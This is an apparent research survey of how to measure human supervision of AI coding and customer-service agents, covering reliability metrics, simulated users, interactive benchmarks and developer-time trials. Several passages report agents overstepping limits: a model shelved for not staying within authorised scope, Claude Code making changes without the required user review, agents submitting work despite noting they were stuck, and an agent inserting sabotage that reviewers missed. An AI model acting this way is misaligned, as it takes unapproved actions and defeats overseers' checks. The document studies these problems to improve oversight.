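An ordinary coding benchmark gives every model the same problem and the same tests. Once a person can step in, two models no longer face the same task. If a supervisor tells one agent after ten minutes that the fault is in a different file, that agent has a clue that a second agent, which made some other mistake, never received. The supervisor can also change the code. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tested agents on projects while the user was editing them, and 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the user's conflicting code at the end.

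Supervisors also differ in when they want to hear from an agent. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected came up. People's preferences change as they gain or lose trust in the agent.

If an evaluator replaces the person with a fixed script, a new agent can't get answers to unexpected questions, and a scripted correction may address a mistake it never made.

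Some researchers have tried to get around this by testing how consistently the agent works alone. Others have an AI model play the user.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent run, then over k runs

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

Researchers call the first pass@k and the second pass^k. With p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%. Pass@k is suitable when the user can easily recognise a good attempt and throw away the rest, but pass^k is more relevant to someone who wants to stop checking the model's work.

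The two figures differ this much only if failures occur at random. An agent that always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the others scores 80% on both.

### Whether reliability rose as fast as accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail 20% of the time and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

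| Dimension | What it measures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little; smaller models were often at least as consistent |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new formats and rewording | Most models coped with failures and formats; rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Average confidence became more realistic, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
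| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Violations fell markedly |

An overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose much less than accuracy over 24 months. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

This seems to contradict the users who said they could leave newer models alone, but Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For a task that an agent solves in a share p of its runs, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time therefore both score 0.36, though a user would have far less to correct with the second. The overall score also penalises agents for taking a different route to the same answer, which many users wouldn't mind.

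On GAIA, newer models failed less often but were no better at indicating which results to check. This finding on predictability is more worrying for anyone hoping to supervise less. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 tasks. If it marks 20 results as doubtful and nine of the failures are among them, the user can check those 20 and miss only one failure. If its doubts are no better than chance, checking the 20 it marks will catch about two.

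The study has only 26 customer-service tasks, because an earlier audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. It also used a single harness for each benchmark. An earlier preprint of the study miscalculated outcome consistency, so figures from that version may be wrong.

### Simulated customers

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. An AI model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent being tested talks to the customer, looks things up in a database and must follow the rules of the business it represents. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state.

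In June 2025, Sierra released τ²-bench, in which the agent must guide a customer who also has to take actions. A third version followed in March 2026, with tests of voice conversations and of searching large collections of company documents. According to Sierra, the best text models succeed on about 85% of single attempts at the tasks that the voice test shares with the original benchmark. It names Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the last two months of 2025, so this test doesn't single out Opus 4.5. Harder variants still leave room for improvement, such as banking tasks that require searching documents, where Sierra put the best single-attempt success rate at about 37%.

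These customers supply information and react to the agent, but they don't inspect its work. For that, researchers had to build a simulated programmer.

### Simulated supervisors for coding agents

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned recorded sessions between programmers and agents into 109 repeatable tasks. For each task, they listed what the original user had wanted and what had prompted each follow-up message. The agent being tested gets the original opening request. After each of the agent's turns, a model playing the user reads a summary of the agent's work and either sends a message or stays silent. A model judge grades the final code against a list of goals fixed in advance.

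The researchers counted each message that called the work wrong or incomplete as one correction and each hint as a fifth of a correction. All seven models used the same harness and attempted every task twice.

| Model | Solved per run | Solved in both runs | Corrections per run | Minutes per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
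| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

Opus 4.8 solved 52% of the tasks in both runs. It would have solved only 40% in both if every task had been equally hard for it, so its failures tended to recur on the same tasks.

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, corrections fell by 13%. This is the closest any benchmark comes to measuring what Alderson described. The share of tasks solved also rose by five points, so an ordinary score would have shown progress too. Across the seven models, corrections and success had a correlation of −0.92. Some of that is unavoidable, since unfinished work needs more corrections and also fails the final grading. Still, the results show no sign of a large drop in supervision that the success rate missed.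 Wu and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.5, so their results can't show what happened in November 2025.

The simulated user never edits the code, and it can speak only between turns, so it can't stop an agent that has just started installing the wrong framework. The tasks are also a narrow selection from 11,260 sessions, because each needed a clear goal and a result the researchers could check.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) started from existing benchmark tasks instead. Its simulated user begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and reveals the remaining requirements a few at a time. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the 75 tasks when it had all the requirements at the start, but only 26.7% when it had to get them from the user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and Sonnet 4.6 from 21.3% to 18.8%. Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6 shrank from 29 points to eight,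 though each score with the simulated user has a margin of error of about seven points. For someone who reveals requirements gradually, the ordinary benchmark exaggerated the difference between the two models.

Some failures happened because the simulated user never mentioned a necessary requirement, which accounted for about 12% of the causes that the researchers assigned. Opus 4.8 also solved fewer tasks with a user modelled on terse, demanding senior developers (22.7%) than with a neutral user who gave requirements when asked (29.3%).

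A low message count can be misleading. Kimi K2.6 had only about three exchanges with the demanding user, compared with about seven for the other models, because it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user had finished explaining. It also had one of the two lowest success rates in that test.

### Knowing when to ask

A good agent should sometimes ask for help. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave agents shortened versions of 500 SWE-bench problems and found that they didn't ask for the missing details unless the prompt told them to.

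Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models could already solve, then removed, contradicted or made vague three to five pieces of information in each. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent usually discovers such gaps only after it has started work. It can ask a simulated human questions. The simulated human provides the missing information if the question is about a real gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

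The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three runs, and the share of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Database: all information given | Database: had to ask | Gaps found | Software: all information given | Software: had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
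| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

On the database tasks, the four models score within five points of one another when they are given all the information, but the gap grows to 34 points when they have to ask for it. An ordinary benchmark would have missed most of that difference, and usage records might have made GPT-5.3-Codex look the most independent because it so rarely asked its users questions.

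To stop agents from scoring well by asking about everything, the researchers combine the share of gaps found, R, with the share of questions that were relevant, P:

ASK-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has R = 80% but P = 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. On the software tasks, only about a quarter of Opus 4.6's questions were relevant. In 45% of what the researchers classed as alignment failures, the model noted that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

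These results were soon out of date. In June 2026, Opus 4.7 led the test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 27.7% of tasks solved. By October 22, the leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, presumably on the same measure.

The rise probably overstates the change in behaviour. An agent must fill every gap to solve a task, so small improvements compound. If gaps are independent and the agent solves every task whose gaps it fills, the share of gaps it finds only has to rise from about 53% to 79% for its score to rise from 24% to 80%. The leaderboard also counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. If runs are independent and the tasks equally hard, a score of 79.7% means a single run succeeds about 41% of the time.

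Companies can also train models to ask relevant questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for such questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. That suggests the model learned a general skill, though a company could also have used the 200 public tasks to learn what scores well on this test. Meta, whose model leads the leaderboard, owns a large stake in Scale AI, which runs it.

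### How simulated users differ from real ones

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 AI models in that role. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers, up to 77.8% of the time.

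The simulators were easier to deal with than people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators also volunteered more details and complained less. Using a more capable model didn't reliably make the simulation more realistic.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Because the error depends on difficulty, it could distort a comparison between two agents.

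Both studies concern customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. The evidence for coding is thinner. Wu and colleagues showed pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with their simulator, to four people, who mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulator's messages were plausible, but it might still step in more or less often than a real supervisor.

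*UserSWE* (2026) tries to make simulated programmers less uniform. In 20,859 real sessions, developers' styles changed from one message to the next, so the benchmark draws a sequence of styles for each task in advance and uses it for every agent. This keeps the comparison fair, but the simulated user's manner can't change in response to how well the agent is doing. A real user would probably become less patient with an agent that kept breaking the project.

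### What went wrong with counts of self-driving interventions

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, times when the technology failed or the safety driver had to take over. Commentators used to rank the companies by miles per disengagement. Baidu's figure rose from about 206 miles in 2018 to 18,050 in 2019, above Waymo's 13,219.

Baidu recorded only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, so its true average distance between disengagements could plausibly have been between 8,000 and 49,000 miles. The comparison would have been unreliable even with more data, because each company chose its own routes. A car on a quiet suburban road needs less help than one in the middle of San Francisco, so a company could improve its figure by moving its cars to easier roads.

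The companies also had some choice in what to count. In 2018 Apple began counting only the disengagements it considered important, which greatly reduced its total. Even if every company used the same definition, one whose drivers take over at the first sign of trouble would report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, so it could rank lower because its drivers are more cautious.

A public ranking of AI companies by interventions per session would have the same faults. The tasks employees give an agent correspond to the routes, and Anthropic's two series already give different counts for the same month. A fair comparison needs the same tasks, the same definition and supervisors who have no reason to favour either model.

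### Fewer corrections, but less obedience

An agent may need fewer corrections and still be more dangerous to leave alone. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model was the planned successor to OpenAI's flagship, so greater capability had not been enough to make it follow instructions.

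One possible reason is that a weak agent stops at an obstacle it can't get past, while a stronger one may find a way round that nobody approved. But the decision doesn't establish a general trend, because OpenAI's tests were internal and the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tasks.

Counting interventions is a poor way to detect this problem, because users can't object to actions they never see. In a small trial by Shukla and colleagues, Claude Code was instructed in writing to let the user review certain changes, but it made two of them without asking. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests for such behaviour by giving the agent a persistent fault. It records whether the agent keeps trying pointlessly, makes unsafe requests, or gives up on a fault it could have repaired. Any test of supervision should count unauthorised actions separately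 from ordinary mistakes.

### A test built to measure supervision

A purpose-built trial could compare how two models handle the same request. Usage records don't allow this comparison because only one system answers each prompt, as in Baumann and colleagues' data.

Suppose 24 developers each supervise agents on 12 tasks, six with an older model and six with a newer one, in random order. There are 48 tasks in all, so each is attempted three times with each model. Both models run in the same harness, which hides the model's name. Afterwards, the developers guess which model they had, to check whether hiding the name worked.

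Software records every intervention and the minutes spent specifying, correcting and reviewing. While the agent runs, the developers do other paid work, so time spent watching the agent reduces how much of that work they finish. Two graders who don't know which model was used decide whether the code can be merged, estimate how long any repairs would take and note anything the agent did outside its instructions. The main result is human minutes per task, including repairs.

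Suppose a task takes 50 minutes of human time with the older model, and sessions vary with a standard deviation of 30 minutes after adjusting for differences between tasks and between developers. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a ten-minute saving takes 144 sessions per model, or 288 in total. At $100 an hour, the costs would be roughly as follows.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
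| Preparing tasks | 48 tasks, 15 hours each | $72,000 |
| Developers | 288 sessions, 2 hours each | $57,600 |
| Grading | 288 results, 2 graders, 45 minutes each | $43,200 |
| Running the models | 288 sessions, $12 each | $3,500 |
| Total | | about $176,000 |

The $12 is about what Raghavendra and colleagues paid per interactive session with Opus 4.8. The 30-minute spread is the least certain assumption. If it were 60 minutes, the trial would need four times as many sessions, and everything except task preparation would cost about $417,000 instead of $104,000.

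A later round could reuse the tasks if they stayed private, but it would need new developers, since the first group would know the solutions. It would also have to retest the older model, because developers will have become better at using agents.

Simulated supervisors are far cheaper than human ones, because running the models accounts for only 2% of the budget. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds. For coding agents, evaluators could run the simulation for every new model and the human trial perhaps once a year. They should also compare the minutes saved in the two, because a simulator could rank two models correctly and still be badly wrong about how much supervision the better one needs.

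## Experiments and surveys on developers' time

Since 2025 METR has been paying programmers to record how long their work takes with and without AI. These times include most of the burden of supervising the AI, but they don't separate supervision from ordinary programming.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which used the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Its 16 developers had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real issues they wanted to resolve, each meant to take no more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Developers could use any AI tool on 136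 issues, and usually chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could use none on the other 110.

The researchers estimated the percentage change in average time:

S = (time with AI allowed / time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

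Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. This supervision took about 15 minutes of the 119-minute job, almost as long as the 19 minutes lost, even without counting the time spent writing prompts.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools in conditions that didn't favour them. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers lost more time on the issues they knew best. Becker and colleagues thought that more reliable models could speed up the same people on the same projects. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. There is less reason to expect better models to correct the developers' misjudgement of their own speed.

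Working time also doesn't measure effort. Some developers found that the work took less effort with AI, so a tool could make supervision easier without saving time.

### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR (2026) started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
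|---|---:|---:|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

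Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of a real saving. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20% overall. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40, the trial covers 70 tasks and the measured saving is only 7%. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same bias, since the participant who wrote about it also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing by hand.

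METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent was running. This last problem may be the most serious for measuring supervision, since it will get worse as agents run for longer.

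METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its figures probably understate the gain. It is now changing the study's design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or set fixed tasks instead of letting developers choose their own. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to turn down the whole trial.

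### Giving everyone AI and changing only the model

A trial that compared an older model with a newer one would not require anyone to give up AI. A developer who refuses to program by hand might agree to use Opus 4.5 for half the tasks and Opus 4.6 for the rest. The result would also be better evidence of whether models had improved, because a comparison with unaided work measures the total benefit of AI, including what earlier models could already do.

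The refusals could return if the models were too far apart, because someone used to an agent from late 2026 may not want to spend a week with one from early 2025. But if the models are close together, the difference between them will be small and hard to detect. If METR's interval for the new developers is a 95% interval, a trial with the same amount of noise would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the newer model cut working time by at least about 16%. Detecting a 10% cut would take nearly three times as many tasks.

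METR's published list of alternatives doesn't include a comparison of model generations. The trials on OpenHands did assign models at random, but they measured users' satisfaction rather than their time. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that developers will accept a trial that gives them AI in both conditions. Sixteen developers did matched coding tasks with and without a new dashboard for supervising several agents. The trial varied the dashboard, though, so it didn't compare successive models.

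METR's two trials allow a rough, indirect comparison of earlier and later AI tools, because both measured AI against unaided work. The returning developers in the later trial took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, compared with 1.19 times for all 16 developers in the first trial. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 gives 0.69, which would mean developers took 31% less time with the later tools than with the earlier ones. If we treat the two estimates as independent and their intervals as 95% intervals, the reduction could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

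That is some evidence of a real gain during 2025, but the models may not account for all of it. The developers had gained months of practice, the harnesses had changed, and only 10 of the original 16 developers came back. The withheld tasks, on the other hand, would make the estimate understate the gain. The figure also pools all work from August onwards, so it can't show whether the gain came with Opus 4.5 in November.

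### More code for somebody to review

Both trials measured the time developers spent on their own work, including changes they made after review, but not the time others spent reviewing it. Company records can show what happened to review time.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This removes the effect of anything that raised everyone's output, such as a busy season.

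The company came close to doubling its output per engineer in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Developers' pull requests rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Under the strictest controls for calendar month, the gain reached about 50%. At most a fifth of it came from people working on more days. These figures are probably higher than most companies would see, because the company had unusually good conditions for AI, including no limits on its use, and developers chose when to start using it. Old repositories showed barely any gain, which may be why METR's first trial, on projects about ten years old, found none.

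The study period included the releases of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but He and colleagues couldn't separate the gains from each because the company's logs don't record which model a developer used. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose most steeply after Opus 4.5 came out, reaching about 90%, but the company was also expanding its use of agents around the same time.

Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. People increasingly approved them without comment, and within months of the announcement automated reviewers were covering more of them than humans. Yet developers reverted merged changes at the same rate as before. This could mean that agents' code needed less human checking, or that the automated reviewers worked well. But reverts are a crude measure. If reviewers stop asking for clearer code, that may not cause any reverts, but it may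 slow down whoever later changes the code. The same revert rate on twice as many pull requests also means about twice as many reverts.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that run remotely raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180% in total, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. The number of new apps in major app stores also grew, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

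Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. In a simplified version that gives the two equal weight,

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the output and ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate of that substitutability, 0.25, corresponds to ρ = −3. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the supply of code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. But if code were unlimited, halving the human effort needed for each unit of output would double the output. On this model a large fall in supervision should show up in releases, and if developers' hours stayed the same, 30% more releases means about 23% less human time for each one. The fall could be larger if people spent the time saved on bigger releases. The study compares generations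 of tools rather than models, although its estimated effects did track the timing of major model launches.

Reviewers in other companies seem to have become busier. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises an Ars Technica report on research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard. They used Jellyfish's records from more than 700 companies. After companies introduced coding agents, pull requests rose by 23% and comments per request by 35%. The time from submission to merging rose by 49%, and the share of requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. The number of completed issues didn't change significantly.

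Multiplying the first two figures suggests that total review comments rose by about 66%. AI wrote 23.3% of all comments, so even if it had written none before, people were writing roughly a quarter more than before. At these companies, at least some of the supervision had moved from the person running the agent to the colleagues who reviewed the work. There is little sign that total supervision fell, since the companies finished no more issues than before.

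Public projects show a different pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. Humans also reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Fewer comments per line could mean better code, tired reviewers, or longer pull requests with the same number of comments. Without records of how long people spent reading, we can't tell whether they supervised less because the code needed less supervision or because they couldn't keep up.

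### What supervising an agent consists of

Several studies from 2026 asked developers how they work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They identified four kinds of oversight: configuring the agent beforehand, planning with it, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result.

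Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers think aloud while working on their own projects for about 40 minutes each in *The Work Behind Delegation*. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised their agents. The researchers separated out some easily overlooked activities, such as waiting for the agent, fixing its code by hand, and turning repeated advice into instructions the agent can reuse.

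Most of this work never enters an intervention count.

| Work | What the developer does | Does an intervention count include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Configures the agent before the first prompt | No |
| Planning | Settles the goal and approach, often with the agent | Only changes to a plan the agent has started on |
| Monitoring and waiting | Follows progress or waits for the agent to finish | No, unless the developer steps in |
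| Correction | Tells the agent what to do differently | Yes |
| Review | Checks the finished code | No |
| Manual fixes | Edits the code directly | Only if the work is unfinished and the log captures the edit |
| Reusable instructions | Writes down repeated advice for later tasks | No |

Developers can also move work between these rows. Suppose a developer spends two hours writing instructions that prevent two three-minute corrections per task. The number of interventions falls immediately, but the developer doesn't break even on time until the twentieth task. Park and colleagues found that developers on Reddit were writing such instructions, putting more effort into planning, and having other agents do some of the supervising.

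Even if each task needs less supervision, people may not spend less of their day supervising. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several agents at once, usually two to four. The interviewees often started another agent because they were waiting for the first. One of them, who ran five or six, was almost always answering an agent's questions or redirecting it, and said it was like coding full-time again. A survey of that person's working day would show no drop in supervision, even if the agents had improved a lot.

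The number of agents a person can run also depends on the software. Developers using the dashboard in Long and colleagues' experiment completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. But they didn't feel more in control or better able to redirect the agents. The dashboard made it easier to see which agent needed attention, but developers still had to understand the code to know what to tell the agent.

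Review may be the hardest part to measure, because the time it takes doesn't show whether it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which saves time but misses the kinds of faults that lead maintainers to reject code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Of the 21 engineers whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review, which was the most common worry. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code, a loss that may not become apparent until the agent gets stuck and someone has to take over.

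These are small samples of keen and experienced users, and most interviewees in two of the studies worked at one company. They can show that the activities exist, but not how many minutes a typical developer spends on each.

### What people can report about their own time

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, so companies will probably keep using them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three differently worded questions about how much AI multiplied the value of their work, and the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

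Both answers can be right for the same person. Suppose AI lets a researcher do a 40-hour week's work in 30 hours. The researcher spends the other 10 hours having an agent build dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 10 hours of the usual work done without AI. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the speed-up is threefold, but that output is worth only 25% more than a normal week's. A better model that encourages people to take on more such work would raise the speed-up much faster than the value.

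To check how reliable the answers were, METR compared each person's replies to the different questions. It removed only 3% of respondents for serious inconsistencies, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they could also have been overcorrecting.

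The first trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both self-reports and measured results from the same people on the same question. Tasks in that trial took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed. Dividing the reported threefold speed-up by 1.5 would reduce it to twofold, but that correction comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, so it is a poor basis for adjusting a different group's answers a year later.

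The change in respondents' estimates over time may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, a rise of about 50%. If they overstated both figures by the same factor, the percentage rise would still be correct. But they gave both answers in 2026, so the 2025 figure relies on memory, and someone who has just had a good month with a new agent may remember the old one as worse than it was. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would allow comparisons that don't rely on memory. It also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers, who may be less biased about an employee's gains than the employee is.

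People who build AI models may be no better than other developers at estimating how much the models speed up their work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

Using a model's guesses instead of people's doesn't solve the problem. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model judge read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people spent gave savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. As with the dashboards, a task can count as saving many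 hours even if nobody would have done it by hand.

The developers in the first trial misjudged how much difference AI made to their time, but their forecasts for individual issues had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. A survey could therefore ask developers right after each task how many minutes they spent on instructions, corrections and review, and researchers could compare models through random assignment instead of asking developers to compare them. Many developers who run several agents at once can no longer say how they spent their time, so they would need software that records which agent they are attending to.
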